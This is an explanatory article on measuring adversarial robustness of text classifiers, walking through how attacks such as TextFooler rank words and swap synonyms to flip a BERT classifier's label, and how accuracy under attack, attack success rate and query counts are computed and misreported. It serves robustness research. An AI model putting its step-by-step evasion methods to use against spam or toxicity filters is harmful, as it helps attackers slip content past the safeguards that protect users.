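# Measuring the adversarial robustness of text classifiers: accuracy under attack, attack success rate, query count and modification rate

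## How an attack on a text classifier is run and recorded

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. For example, a spam filter labels email as spam or legitimate, and a sentiment model labels reviews as positive or negative. People may reword their text to get past a classifier, and by 2004 spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get through filters. Adversarial robustness is how reliably a classifier gives the right label when someone rewrites its inputs to make it fail.

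Researchers measure a text classifier's adversarial robustness by running an attack, a program that takes texts from a test set and alters each one until the classifier's label changes or there are no more alterations to try. They usually report four numbers. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which the attack finds no successful alteration. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. The query count is the number of texts the attack submits to the classifier, and the modification rate is the share of words it changes.

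The classifier under attack is called the target classifier, or often the "victim model" in papers. An adversarial example is an altered text that the target classifier gets wrong although the correct label is supposed to be the same as before. The idea comes from image recognition. *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, a page in the documentation of the open-source attack library TextAttack, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels an airliner after someone adds noise too faint for a human to notice. Word changes have no such equivalent, because anyone who compares the two versions can see that one word has replaced another. Changes to individual characters can be harder to notice. For example, one attack in TextAttack's current list inserts invisible characters or swaps letters for lookalikes.

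Most attackers therefore settle for a text that is similar to the original. Some keep its appearance much the same, changing only a typo or two, while others try to preserve its meaning. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which tries to preserve meaning by replacing words with synonyms. Its usual target is BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers adapt to classification by further training. In one case, TextFooler reversed a BERT-based sentiment classifier's prediction by replacing "perfect" with "spotless" in a review.

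### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the library of the same name, splits every attack into a goal, a set of permitted changes, a set of constraints and a search method.

The goal defines what counts as success, usually any wrong label (an untargeted attack) but sometimes one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). It also provides a score, such as one minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label, so that the program can measure how close a failed attempt came to succeeding.

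The "transformation" is the set of permitted changes used to generate candidates. A program might look up synonyms in a thesaurus, use a language model to fill a blank, or scramble the letters of a word. It does not check the quality of the candidates at this stage.

Constraints are the rules an altered text must satisfy to be valid. Some limit the amount of change, such as the percentage of words altered. Others check grammar or use a second model to estimate whether the meaning is preserved. According to TextAttack's *Attack API Reference*, constraints apply at two points. Before the search, they determine which words may be changed, and during the search, they filter every batch of candidates. A candidate that fails the filter is never sent to the target classifier, so it doesn't add to the query count.

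The search method determines which candidates to try and in what order. The table shows the parts into which Morris and colleagues divide six attacks. All six also do not change stop words (function words such as "the" and "when").

| Attack | Permitted changes | Further constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Synonyms from a space of word vectors | Word similarity, same part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first |
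| BAE | Words that BERT proposes for a blank | Same part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy, most important word first |
| PWWS | Synonyms from the WordNet dictionary | None | Greedy, most important word first |
| DeepWordBug | Inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced letters | At most 30 character edits | Greedy, most important word first |
| PSO | Related words from the HowNet dictionary | None | Particle swarm (a population of altered texts that evolves over many rounds) |
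| HotFlip | Words chosen with the model's gradients | At most two words, word similarity, same part of speech | Beam search (several partial solutions kept at once) |

The permitted changes and the constraints together define the search space, which is all the altered versions of a text that the attack may use. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) calculate that a text of W words, each with T possible substitutes, has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions before any constraints are applied. A twenty-word review with five substitutes for each word has more than three quadrillion. Every search method in the table tries only some of the search space, so it can miss an adversarial example that exists.

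### What the attacker can see

The shortcuts available to an attacker depend on what the attacker can learn about the target classifier. White-box attacks such as HotFlip need access to the model itself, including its weights, to calculate from its gradients which words matter most and which replacements would do the most damage.

In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts to the classifier and read its answers. A query is one submitted text and the answer to it. The attacker may set a query budget, which is the maximum number of queries the attack may make for one text. In a score-based attack, the answer includes the classifier's confidence, such as "positive, 0.91". In a label-only attack, which papers usually call "hard-label", the answer is only the label, such as "positive".

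An attacker who can see confidence scores can delete one word, see the score for "positive" fall from 0.91 to 0.58, and conclude that the word matters. If the classifier returns only labels, the output is "positive" both before and after the deletion, so the attacker learns very little. Label-only attacks therefore often start by replacing several words at random until the label changes, then search for a version closer to the original that still gets the wrong label.

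A paper that calls an attack "black-box" may still assume access to the classifier's confidence scores. TextFooler, for example, is a black-box attack that needs them. Ghosh and Rusert (2025), in *BinarySelect to Improve Accessibility of Black-Box Attack Research*, also use "black-box" for this kind of access, and note that some earlier work called it "grey-box".

A transfer attack avoids most of the querying because the attacker builds adversarial examples against a substitute model and submits only the finished text to the target classifier. Jin and colleagues took film reviews altered by TextFooler that had fooled one of three classifiers and gave them to the other two, which still labelled between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly, depending on the pair. On a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the range was 49.4% to 67.7%. TextFooler is not designed to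 produce texts that fool other models, so an attack built for transfer might well do better.

### TextFooler on one short review

Four public English datasets recur in this literature. MR contains single sentences from film reviews, about 20 words each, and AG News contains short news items, about 43 words each, labelled with one of four topics. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, about 150 words each, and IMDB contains full-length film reviews, about 215 words each. These longer texts generally take more queries to attack. MR, Yelp and IMDB label each text as positive or negative.

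Take an invented review of the MR kind, twelve words long, whose correct label is positive:

*The plot is thin but the acting is superb and quietly moving.*

The scores and synonym lists that follow are invented too. The steps are TextFooler's.

The program first submits the review unchanged, which counts as one query. The classifier correctly labels it "positive" with confidence 0.91, so the attack can proceed.

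**Rank the words.** The program deletes the first word, submits the other eleven and notes the confidence. Then it puts the word back, deletes the second, and so on to the end. Twelve deletions cost twelve queries, which brings the total to 13. A word's importance is the drop in confidence that its deletion causes:

importance(w) = confidence in the correct label with w − confidence without w

Deleting "superb" lowers the confidence to 0.58, so "superb" scores 0.33. Deleting "moving" lowers it to 0.74, so "moving" scores 0.17. "But" scores 0.08. Deleting "thin" makes the review look better and raises the confidence to 0.95, so "thin" scores −0.04. If deleting a word had flipped the label by itself, TextFooler would have added the rise in the wrong label's confidence to the drop in the right label's confidence, which doubles the score when there are only two labels.

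The program now removes the stop words from the ranking, including "but", despite its score of 0.08. Six words remain, with "superb" and "moving" at the top. TextAttack's version of this search excludes the stop words before ranking and deletes only the other six, so ranking the words in this review would take six queries instead of twelve.

Much of the attack's power comes from ranking the words by importance. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT on MR by swapping words in random order, keeping the share of changed words constant, BERT still labelled 68.3% of the reviews correctly, compared with 11.5% when the words were ranked. Deleting words one at a time to rank them remains common. Ghosh and Rusert describe it in 2025 as the approach that black-box attacks have relied on, and propose a more efficient way to find the important words.

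The program **finds substitutes for "superb"** by looking up its nearest neighbours in a space of word vectors, which are lists of numbers arranged so that synonyms lie close together. It takes at most 50 neighbours, each with a cosine similarity to "superb" above 0.7 (the maximum is 1). Suppose nine qualify. The part-of-speech filter then removes two of them, "superbly" and "excellence", because they are not adjectives.

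The program then tries each of the seven remaining candidates in the sentence. A separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, converts the sentence before and after each swap into vectors, and the program measures how close they are. It discards the three candidates that fall below the similarity threshold and tests the other four on the classifier, which takes four queries and brings the total to 17. None flips the label, but "wondrous" lowers the confidence the most, to 0.64, so it replaces "superb". The search is called greedy because it takes the best swap available at each step and never reconsiders it.

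**Find substitutes for "moving".** The program repeats the lookup and the filters, this time on the sentence that already contains "wondrous". Three candidates survive, and three more queries bring the total to 20. "Touching" leaves the confidence at 0.57. "Stirring" takes it to 0.46 and "poignant" to 0.41, and since there are only two labels, both now produce "negative". When several candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is closest in meaning to the original review, not the one that hurts the classifier most. Say that is "stirring". The program stops there and never touches the four remaining words:

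*The plot is thin but the acting is wondrous and quietly stirring.*

The attack changed two of the twelve words, or 16.7%, and used 20 queries. By coincidence, Jin and colleagues report the same average percentage for BERT on MR, but with an average of 166 queries. MR reviews are about 20 words long, so that percentage implies three or more swaps per text, and each swap can have up to 50 candidate words.

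Nobody reads the altered text while the attack runs. The program treats the original's correct label as still correct, and only the filters guard against changes of meaning, which they often miss. Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other". In their published algorithm, the sentence filter compares each candidate with the text as it stands after earlier swaps, so several small shifts in meaning can add up to a larger one that the filter never measures.

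Filter settings also affect the result. Removing the sentence filter lowered BERT's accuracy under attack on MR reviews from 11.5% to 6.2%, and the average number of queries from 166 to 131. The version of TextFooler in Morris and colleagues' library accepts neighbours with a word similarity as low as 0.5, while the original paper reports a minimum of 0.7. It also skips the sentence filter for texts shorter than 15 words, which would include the invented review.

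### The record of a run

The program records a result for each text. TextAttack's *Attack Result API Reference* distinguishes three outcomes that matter for a classifier. A text is "skipped" if the target classifier mislabels it before any changes are made, because there is no correct prediction to change. It is "failed" if the search ends without an adversarial example, and "successful" if the search finds one. The record holds the original text and, for a success, the altered one, so anyone can count the changed words. TextAttack also stores the final score and the number of queries.

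The entry for the invented review would list a successful attack, with 20 queries and 2 of 12 words changed. If the label had stayed the same after the program had tried replacing all six eligible words, the entry would list a failed attack. That would not show that the review has no adversarial example, because a better search might find one. The program does not try every combination of replacements. Once it had chosen "wondrous", for example, it never tried "splendid" together with "poignant".

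TextAttack's introductory page reports a real run in which DeepWordBug attacked 200 film reviews. The target was an LSTM, a type of neural network older than BERT that processes a text word by word. The program skipped 43 reviews, failed on 29 and succeeded on 128. The page reports that the attack changed 15.5% of the words and made 32.7 queries on average over "157 successful attacks". But 157 is the number of attacks attempted, so it is unclear whether the averages include the 29 failures. Including them could noticeably change the average query count, because a greedy attack fails only after working through every word it was allowed to change.

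All four metrics are computed from this record. Accuracy under attack is the number of reviews the classifier still classified correctly after the attack, 29, divided by all 200. Attack success rate is the 128 successes divided by the 157 attempts. The query count and the modification rate are averages over individual entries, so they depend on which entries the researcher includes.

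## Accuracy under attack and attack success rate

DeepWordBug's run against the LSTM skipped 43 reviews, succeeded on 128 and failed on 29. TextAttack's introductory page gives three percentages based on these counts. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered texts that the classifier labels correctly, is 157/200, or 78.5%. Attack success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%. Accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%.

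Any two of these percentages determine the third. Write N for the number of test texts, S for the number of successful attacks and F for the number of failed ones. The program attacks only texts that the classifier labels correctly, so the classifier starts with S + F correct labels:

clean accuracy = (S + F) / N

attack success rate = S / (S + F)

accuracy under attack = F / N

One minus the attack success rate is F / (S + F), the share of attacks that fail. Multiplying that by clean accuracy cancels S + F and leaves F / N:

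accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

For the film reviews, this is 0.785 × 0.185 = 0.145. The identity holds only if all three figures come from the same texts. The evaluation algorithm in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models* (Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow, 2025) uses the identity to calculate accuracy under attack from the other two figures.

Accuracy under attack includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, while attack success rate leaves them out. A company that runs a toxicity detector would probably want accuracy under attack, because it estimates the share of comments the detector would still label correctly if people used this attack on all of them. A mislabelled comment does the same harm whether or not an attacker caused the mistake. A spammer whose emails are being blocked would want the attack success rate, which estimates the chance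 that the attack gets one of them past the filter. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), a paper on adversarial examples, defines the two metrics the same way and uses the success rate to show how vulnerable a model is.

Both figures depend on the strength of the attack. A stronger one might have succeeded on some of the 29 surviving reviews, so accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Both metrics also count an attack as successful even if it changes the meaning of the text.

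### Other definitions in print

Papers often calculate attack success rate by dividing successful attacks by attempted attacks. *GenFighter* (Islam, Serra and Jajodia, 2024) does this when testing a defence for text classifiers, and so does *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025). Other papers give different formulas under the same name.

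Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, take every wrong prediction after the attack and divide by the size of the whole dataset. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, report "adversarial accuracy", which sounds like accuracy under attack but which they define as 100 minus the success rate. Here are the 200 film reviews under each definition:

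| Definition used by | Name of the metric | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextAttack, Islam and colleagues | Attack success rate | 128 / 157 | 81.5% |
| Saxena | Attack success rate | 78.5 − 14.5 | 64.0 points |
| Zhu and colleagues, if initial errors are in the dataset | Attack success rate | (128 + 43) / 200 | 85.5% |
| TextAttack | After-attack accuracy | 29 / 200 | 14.5% |
| Gupta and colleagues | Adversarial accuracy | 100 − 81.5 | 18.5% |

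Saxena's subtraction gives the same answer as dividing the 128 successes by all 200 reviews. But this score can't exceed the classifier's accuracy before the attack, because an attack can only succeed on reviews the classifier had labelled correctly. An attack that fooled the LSTM on all 157 of those reviews would score only 78.5.

Gidatkar and colleagues give two formulas for attack success rate in the same paper. The first divides the number of successful attacks by the number of texts in the whole dataset, and the second divides it by the number of texts that the classifier originally got right. Their results follow the second formula. When they ran TextFooler against BERT on 100 texts, it succeeded on 45 of the 48 that BERT had labelled correctly. They report this as 93.75%, whereas the first formula would have given 45%.

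Zhu and colleagues' formula sets a lower limit on the success rate instead of an upper one. An attack that changed nothing would score 21.5% against the LSTM because of the 43 reviews the LSTM had already mislabelled. *SoK* (2024), a paper on how to study what attackers know about their targets, warns that this kind of success rate rewards attacks on classifiers that already perform poorly. It proposes comparing an attack's score with what unaltered texts would achieve. Zhu and colleagues do describe adversarial examples as altered versions of correctly classified texts, so they may have removed the initial errors before applying the formula, which would bring the result back to 81.5%. The formula alone does not show whether they did, and it is still in use. *PivotAttack* (2026) follows LimeAttack's choice of metrics and describes the success rate only as the proportion of "successfully misclassified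 examples".

Gupta and colleagues also leave some doubt about their success rate, which they define as the percentage of "instances" on which the attack constructs an adversarial example. If "instances" means all 200 reviews, the success rate is 64% and adversarial accuracy is 36%, which counts the 43 reviews the classifier had already misclassified as if it had resisted an attack on them. They ran their attacks with TextAttack, which skips such texts, so 18.5% is the more likely figure.

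Even on that reading, a defence can score well on adversarial accuracy while ruining the classifier. Gupta and colleagues tested SampleShielder, a defence that removes random parts of a text before classifying it. On MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, it had the best adversarial accuracy of any defence they compared, but its clean accuracy was close to that of random guessing, which is about a third. Its accuracy under attack, as defined above, could therefore not have been much higher than a third, however well it resisted attacks. Gupta and colleagues report clean accuracy next to adversarial accuracy and point out the problem themselves.

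Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models*, divide the number of wrong predictions by the number of adversarial examples. But they define an adversarial example as a text that causes a wrong prediction, so the ratio would always be 100%. They presumably mean to divide by the number of attempts.

Papers sometimes report the same quantity under two names. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) lists a "performance drop rate" beside the attack success rate and describes it as the relative decline in performance. The LSTM's accuracy fell by 64 points from 78.5%, a relative decline of 81.5%, which equals the attack success rate. If the two rates differ in a paper that skips texts the classifier already misclassified, they were probably calculated on different sets of texts.

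These definitions estimate different things, so more data would not reconcile them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Comparison requires valid measurement* about jailbreaking, the practice of getting an AI system to comply with harmful requests. Their analogy is a medical trial that compares the two-year survival rate under a new treatment with the three-year survival rate under the old one. The difference might well be statistically significant, but it would not show that the new treatment is better.

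### When the two metrics rank classifiers differently

Even with the standard definitions, accuracy under attack and attack success rate can rank two classifiers in opposite orders. Suppose a researcher runs the same attack against two classifiers on the same 100 texts. Classifier A labels 95 correctly before the attack and 38 after it. Classifier B labels 80 correctly before the attack and 36 after it. A is more robust by accuracy under attack, at 38% to B's 36%. But the attack succeeds on 57 of the 95 texts that A first labeled correctly (60%) and on 44 of B's 80 (55%), so B is more robust by attack success rate.

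B may well be no better than A at resisting the attack, despite its lower attack success rate. Suppose A correctly labels all 80 texts that B does, plus 15 harder ones. After the attack, both classifiers still label the same 36 of the shared 80 correctly, and A also keeps two of the 15 harder texts. A then has 38 survivors out of 95, which matches the figures above. A does at least as well as B on every text, both before and after the attack, but its attack success rate is higher because each harder text it labels correctly gives the attack another target, and probably an easy one.

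The totals alone can't show whether this happened. A researcher who kept the results for each text can check by calculating both success rates on only the texts that both classifiers label correctly.

Published tables contain such reversals. When Islam and colleagues used the synonym attack PWWS against BERT classifiers on AG News, the training method FreeLB++ had a higher accuracy under attack than Flooding-X (65.0% against 64.7%) but also a higher attack success rate (31.7% against 31.3%). These differences are far too small to mean anything, so it is reasonable to treat the two methods as equally robust.

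The same table has a larger and more suspicious reversal on IMDB. Flooding-X has an accuracy under attack of 49.0% and an attack success rate of 47.0%. RanMASK, a defence that masks random words several times and takes a majority vote, has 46.9% and 44.8%. Dividing accuracy under attack by one minus the attack success rate should recover the clean accuracy. This gives 92.5% for Flooding-X, very close to the reported 92.35%, but 85.0% for RanMASK, whose reported clean accuracy is 91.95%.

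Islam and colleagues measured clean accuracy on the full test set of 25,000 reviews but ran the attacks on a random sample of 1,000, so some mismatch is expected. Accuracy on a sample of that size should usually be within about 1.7 points of the full-set figure, but RanMASK is 7 points off. The results for the other two attacks on the same classifier also imply about 85%, so the gap isn't a misprint in one cell. The clean test and the attacks may have used different masking settings, but that is a guess.

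Whether RanMASK ranks above Flooding-X depends on the explanation. If RanMASK's clean accuracy on the sample was 91.95% and its success rate is right, its accuracy under attack should be 50.8%, and it beats Flooding-X on both metrics. If its accuracy under attack is right, the success rate should be 49.0%, and it loses on both. Reporting clean accuracy on the attacked sample as well as on the full test set would have settled the question.

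### Which texts count

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, warn that researchers may introduce "selection bias" by attacking only a sample of the correctly classified texts, typically about 1,000, when they could attack all of them. Their own experiments also used only correctly classified texts, but covered 44,237 of them across 15 combinations of dataset and classifier.

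A random sample is less precise than the full set, but it isn't biased. Bias arises when something other than chance determines which texts are included, as in Liu and colleagues' study, which attacked only texts of 10 to 100 words to keep running times down. IMDB's 25,000 test reviews average 215 words. BERT labelled 90.9% of them correctly, which left roughly 22,700 to attack, but the experiment included only 2,132. The attack succeeded on all of these, but the result covers only short reviews. Longer reviews offer more words to change and also more evidence for the correct label, so it is hard to say in advance how including them would affect the success rate.

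Leaving out texts that the classifier already gets wrong is much easier to defend, because including them would credit the attack with the classifier's own mistakes. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine sound, images and text, gives this reason for excluding them. The drawback is that each classifier is tested on a different set of texts, as A and B were. That doesn't matter when describing a single classifier, but a comparison of several needs to report clean accuracy alongside each success rate.

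Other exclusions are harder to justify. Some of PivotAttack's targets are large language models, which occasionally refuse to answer, and the paper excludes any text that triggers a refusal. Suppose ten of the 29 failed attacks on the film reviews had ended in refusals. Excluding them would raise the success rate from 128/157 (81.5%) to 128/147 (87.1%), even though the attack fooled the classifier on the same number of reviews. Whether a refusal should count as a failed attack depends on what the deployed system does with it. For example, if a filter blocks every message its model refuses to label, an attack that triggers a refusal has failed.

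In many applications, attackers have reason to disguise only one class of text. Spammers disguise spam as legitimate email, for example, but nobody gains much from doing the reverse. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026), which tests detectors of machine-generated text, therefore attacks only the machine-generated texts and calculates the success rate on those the detector caught before the attack.

The identity still works within that one class, but accuracy over the whole test set depends on the mix of classes. For example, if a spam filter labels 90% of each class correctly and an attack succeeds on 60% of the spam it had caught, the filter still catches 36% of the spam. Its overall accuracy is 63% if half the emails are spam and 84.6% if one in ten is, although the attack is equally effective in both cases. Accuracy on spam alone is therefore more informative for such a filter.

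### How precise the percentages are

A different 157 reviews from the same source would have given a somewhat different success rate. The textbook 95% confidence interval, known as the Wald interval, estimates how different. For an observed rate p based on n texts, it is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 128 successes in 157 attempts, the attack success rate is 81.5% plus or minus 6.1 points at 95% confidence, or roughly 75% to 88%. If 29 of 200 reviews are still classified correctly after the attack, accuracy under attack is 14.5% plus or minus 4.9 points. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many texts. With 1,000 attacked texts and the same success rate, the margin would be about 2.4 points.

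The Wald interval is unreliable for small samples, especially when the rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Position* (2025), a paper on language model evaluations, warns against this kind of approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points. A better choice is the Wilson interval. With z = 1.96, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This pulls the centre of the interval towards 50% and keeps both ends between 0% and 100%. The difference is slight for the film reviews, where the Wilson interval runs from 74.7% to 86.8%, but it is larger with fewer texts. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 positive cases. The Wald interval is 76.3% to 99.6%, and the Wilson interval is 71.9% to 95.5%.

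Attack results can rest on far fewer than 30 texts, because the program skips texts that the classifier already misclassifies. Gidatkar and colleagues report that an attack called BERTAttack had a 0% success rate against RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and describe this as "complete resilience". They tested 20 texts, but RoBERTa misclassified 13 of them before any attack, so the 0% comes from seven attacks. The Wald interval for zero successes in seven attacks runs from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 35%, and the more conservative Clopper-Pearson interval from 0% to 41%, so the result is compatible with an attack that succeeds a third of the time.

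By contrast, BERTAttack succeeded on all seven of the texts it attacked against BERT. The difference between seven out of seven and RoBERTa's none out of seven is too large to be luck, even in such small samples. But according to the paper, BERT was classifying the sentiment of film reviews while RoBERTa was answering questions about Wikipedia articles, so the tasks may explain the difference as well as the models do. TextFooler's 93.75% success rate against BERT comes from a larger sample of 48 attacks, with a Wilson interval of about 83% to 98%. However, BERT's clean accuracy in that run was 48%, about what random guessing would achieve on a two-label task, so the classifier may have been faulty before the attack.

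These intervals account only for variation in which texts are sampled. A different attack, another dataset or a retrained copy of the same classifier could shift the result by more than the interval suggests. Chouldechova and colleagues make a similar distinction for red teaming, the adversarial testing of AI systems. They note that confidence intervals account for sampling variation but can't correct a flawed measurement. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier work warning that small samples also make red-team comparisons unreliable.

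When two classifiers are tested on the same texts, a paired test compares them more precisely than two separate intervals do. Suppose A and B are tested on the same 1,000 texts and again have accuracies under attack of 38% and 36%. Treating the results as independent samples gives a difference of 2 points with a margin of 4.2, too wide to show which classifier is better. But most texts may have had the same outcome for both classifiers, and those texts don't help distinguish them.

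McNemar's test uses only the texts on which the two classifiers differ. If 45 texts survived the attack only on A and 25 only on B, the difference is still 2 points but the margin shrinks to 1.6, so A's lead is probably real. If the counts were 130 and 110, the difference would be the same but the margin would be 3.0, so the lead could be chance. The summary table is identical in both cases, so readers can't run the test unless the researchers publish the result for each text.

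The same reasoning applies to two attacks on one classifier. In one comparison limited to 100 queries per text, PivotAttack had a higher success rate than LimeAttack on all five datasets, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. If each dataset contributed 1,000 attacked texts, none of those differences would clearly exceed the margin for two independent samples. A paired test might well show that some of them are real. The agreement between the datasets is some evidence, but not much, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way once in 16 tries on average.

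## Query count

Accuracy under attack and attack success rate do not measure how many queries an attack makes. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, ran nine attacks against BERT on IMDB film reviews, and all but one succeeded more than 90% of the time. Their average query counts ranged from 27 to more than 100,000. This difference matters to an attacker because queries can cost money and attract attention.

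### What goes into the count

Attacking the invented film review took 20 queries: one for the unaltered text, 12 to rank the words and seven to test replacements. Other attacks also use queries at stages that are easier to overlook.

*PivotAttack* argues that many label-only attacks waste queries by starting from a heavily altered text, because they must then search a large space to get back towards the original. Leaving the queries used for the initial random replacements out of the count would make such an attack seem to need fewer queries than it does.

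Some attacks also keep querying after they have succeeded. Yu, Chen and He (2024), in *Query-Efficient Textual Adversarial Example Generation for Black-Box Attacks*, describe one that tries up to 20 times to restore changed words after the label has flipped. Against BERT on MR, it averaged 25 queries per text, but it still succeeded on 71.6% of texts when limited to four queries per text. Most of the 25 queries were probably spent restoring words in texts that already fooled the classifier.

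Repeated texts also complicate the query count. A search can generate the same text twice, for example by swapping word 3 and then word 8 in one branch and making the same swaps in the opposite order in another. According to TextAttack's *Goal Functions API Reference*, the library by default stores up to about a million classifier results, so it can look up the answer to a repeated text. A real attacker could do the same, so counting repeats overstates the number of queries needed. This assumes that the same text always gets the same answer, but RanMASK, the defence that masks random words and takes a vote, can give a different answer the second time.

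Voting defences also complicate the query count, because they run the underlying model several times to produce one prediction. The defence that Enhos and colleagues propose undoes suspicious word swaps in several ways, classifies each version and returns the majority label. This is one query, because the attacker has submitted one text and seen one label. If a program counts runs of the underlying model instead, and the defence classifies ten versions of each text, the program records a 50-query attack as 500 queries. The defence then appears to take ten times as many queries to break as it does, although the defender performs the extra model runs.

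Published query counts for the same attack can differ more than tenfold. Enhos and colleagues report that TextFooler averages 107 queries against BERT on IMDB. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2021) reports 1,130, and both papers give a success rate of about 99%. TextFooler ranks words by deleting them one at a time, and IMDB reviews average more than 200 words, so 107 queries would leave few for testing replacements even if the program skips stop words. The papers may have counted queries differently or attacked reviews of different lengths.

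### How the count grows with the length of the text

Yoo and colleagues compared five search algorithms by attacking BERT and an LSTM with each. They attacked 1,000 texts from Yelp, 500 from MR and 1,000 from SNLI, a set of short sentence pairs where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from the other. Within each comparison, every algorithm could make the same changes under the same constraints, so differences in the results came from the search.

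For a text of W words with T substitutes each, a greedy search that first ranks the words needs W queries for the ranking and at most T for each word it then replaces. The total is at most W + W × T queries, or 120 for 20 words with five substitutes each.

Plain greedy search tries every substitute for every unchanged word in each round and keeps the best swap, without ranking the words. The first round takes W × T queries, the next (W − 1) × T, and so on, for a maximum of T × W(W + 1)/2. This grows with W² × T. The 20-word text could take 1,050 queries.

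Beam search does the same but carries the best b texts into each new round, so the maximum query count grows b times as fast. With b = 8, the maximum for the 20-word text is 7,700. For a 150-word review, the three maximums are 900, 56,625 and 447,750.

Attacks usually succeed or run out of valid candidates long before these limits. The table gives the averages for successful attacks on BERT, with the success rate in brackets. The success rates are low because the substitutes came from a space of word vectors and had to pass strict similarity checks. For the last two methods, p is the number of altered texts in the population (60 here) and g is the number of rounds (at most 20).

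| Search method | Count grows with | MR, about 20 words | Yelp, about 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, most important word first | W × T | 29 (17.0%) | 189 (33.7%) |
| Greedy | W² × T | 35 (20.6%) | 810 (39.5%) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | b × W² × T | 175 (21.8%) | 5,546 (42.7%) |
| Genetic algorithm | g × p × T | 516 (21.8%) | 5,098 (37.6%) |
| Particle swarm | g × p × W × T | 2,413 (21.8%) | 20,279 (47.2%) |

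On MR, greedy search uses only six more queries than the version that ranks words, so skipping the ranking is reasonable there. On Yelp, it uses more than four times as many. Across all their experiments, Yoo and colleagues found that particle swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search, or 10.8 times as many with one outlier included, but its success rate was only 1.2% higher on average.

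### Why the average misleads

Suppose two attacks each try the same 100 texts. Attack A succeeds on 50 of them and uses 50 queries on each. Attack B succeeds on the same 50 at the same cost, and then on 30 more at 500 queries each. A's average over its successes is 50 queries. B's is

(50 × 50 + 30 × 500) / 80 ≈ 219

B is never worse than A on any text. Its average query count is more than four times as high only because B succeeds on hard texts where A fails, and A's average leaves those texts out.

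Query counts are often averaged over successful attacks. Yoo and colleagues report queries "per successful attacked sample", Maheshwary and colleagues average over the adversarial examples they generated, and Enhos and colleagues define their metric as queries per successful adversarial example. The choice of what to average over matters. TextAttack's introductory page, for example, gives an average of 32.7 queries without making clear whether it covers all 157 attempts or only the 128 successes. If it covers all attempts, the run used about 5,130 queries, or 40 per success. If it covers only the successes, they used about 4,190 queries, and those used in the 29 failures are not counted.

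OpenAttack, another open-source attack library, records the number of queries for each attacked text and whether the attack succeeded, which is enough to compute either average. The researcher still has to choose which texts to average over and report that choice.

Including the failures doesn't fix the problem, because the average then depends on when each attack stops. Suppose both attacks spend 1,000 queries on every text they fail to solve. The average over all 100 texts is 525 for A and 375 for B, so B now appears more efficient. But if A is a greedy attack that runs out of words to replace after 60 queries, its average is only 55. A then appears far more efficient than B again, although neither attack has become better or worse at finding adversarial examples.

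Dividing total queries by the number of successes is more useful for an attacker who has many interchangeable texts and needs only some of them to get through. If A stops after 60 unsuccessful queries, it uses 110 queries per success, compared with 469 for B. A spammer with thousands of variants of the same advert might well prefer A, while someone who needs one particular post to get past a filter would prefer B.

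### Success rate within a query budget

A better summary is the attack success rate at a range of query budgets. For a budget of q queries per text, it is

success rate within q = texts solved using at most q queries / texts attacked

The success rate at a given query budget is calculated over all attacked texts, including those the attack hasn't solved. With a budget of 100 queries, attacks A and B both succeed on 50% of texts. With 500, A still succeeds on 50% and B on 80%. When success rate is plotted against budget, B's curve is never below A's, which correctly shows that B is at least as good at every budget.

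This treats a failure as an unfinished search. Similarly, TextAttack's *goal function result* includes the status "SEARCHING", with the comment "In process of searching for a success", and stores the number of queries used so far. Some failures are final, though. A greedy attack that has tried every eligible word can't use a larger budget, so the curve goes flat at that point.

The formula works when every attack had the chance to use q queries. It breaks down if the researcher stopped some searches early, perhaps because a daily limit ran out. Medical researchers face the same problem when patients leave a trial before it ends, and they often use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which here would be

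share unsolved after q queries = product of (1 − dᵢ / nᵢ)

The product runs over every query count, up to q, at which the attack solved at least one text. At each of these counts, dᵢ is the number of texts solved and nᵢ is the number still under attack just before. Suppose an attack solves 50 of 100 texts at 50 queries. The researcher abandons 20 of the others after 200 queries, and the attack solves 18 of the remaining 30 at 500. The estimated share unsolved is (1 − 50/100) × (1 − 18/30) = 20%, so the success rate within 500 queries is 80%. Counting the 20 abandoned texts as failures would give 68%. The estimate assumes that those 20 were no harder than the 30 the attack continued with.

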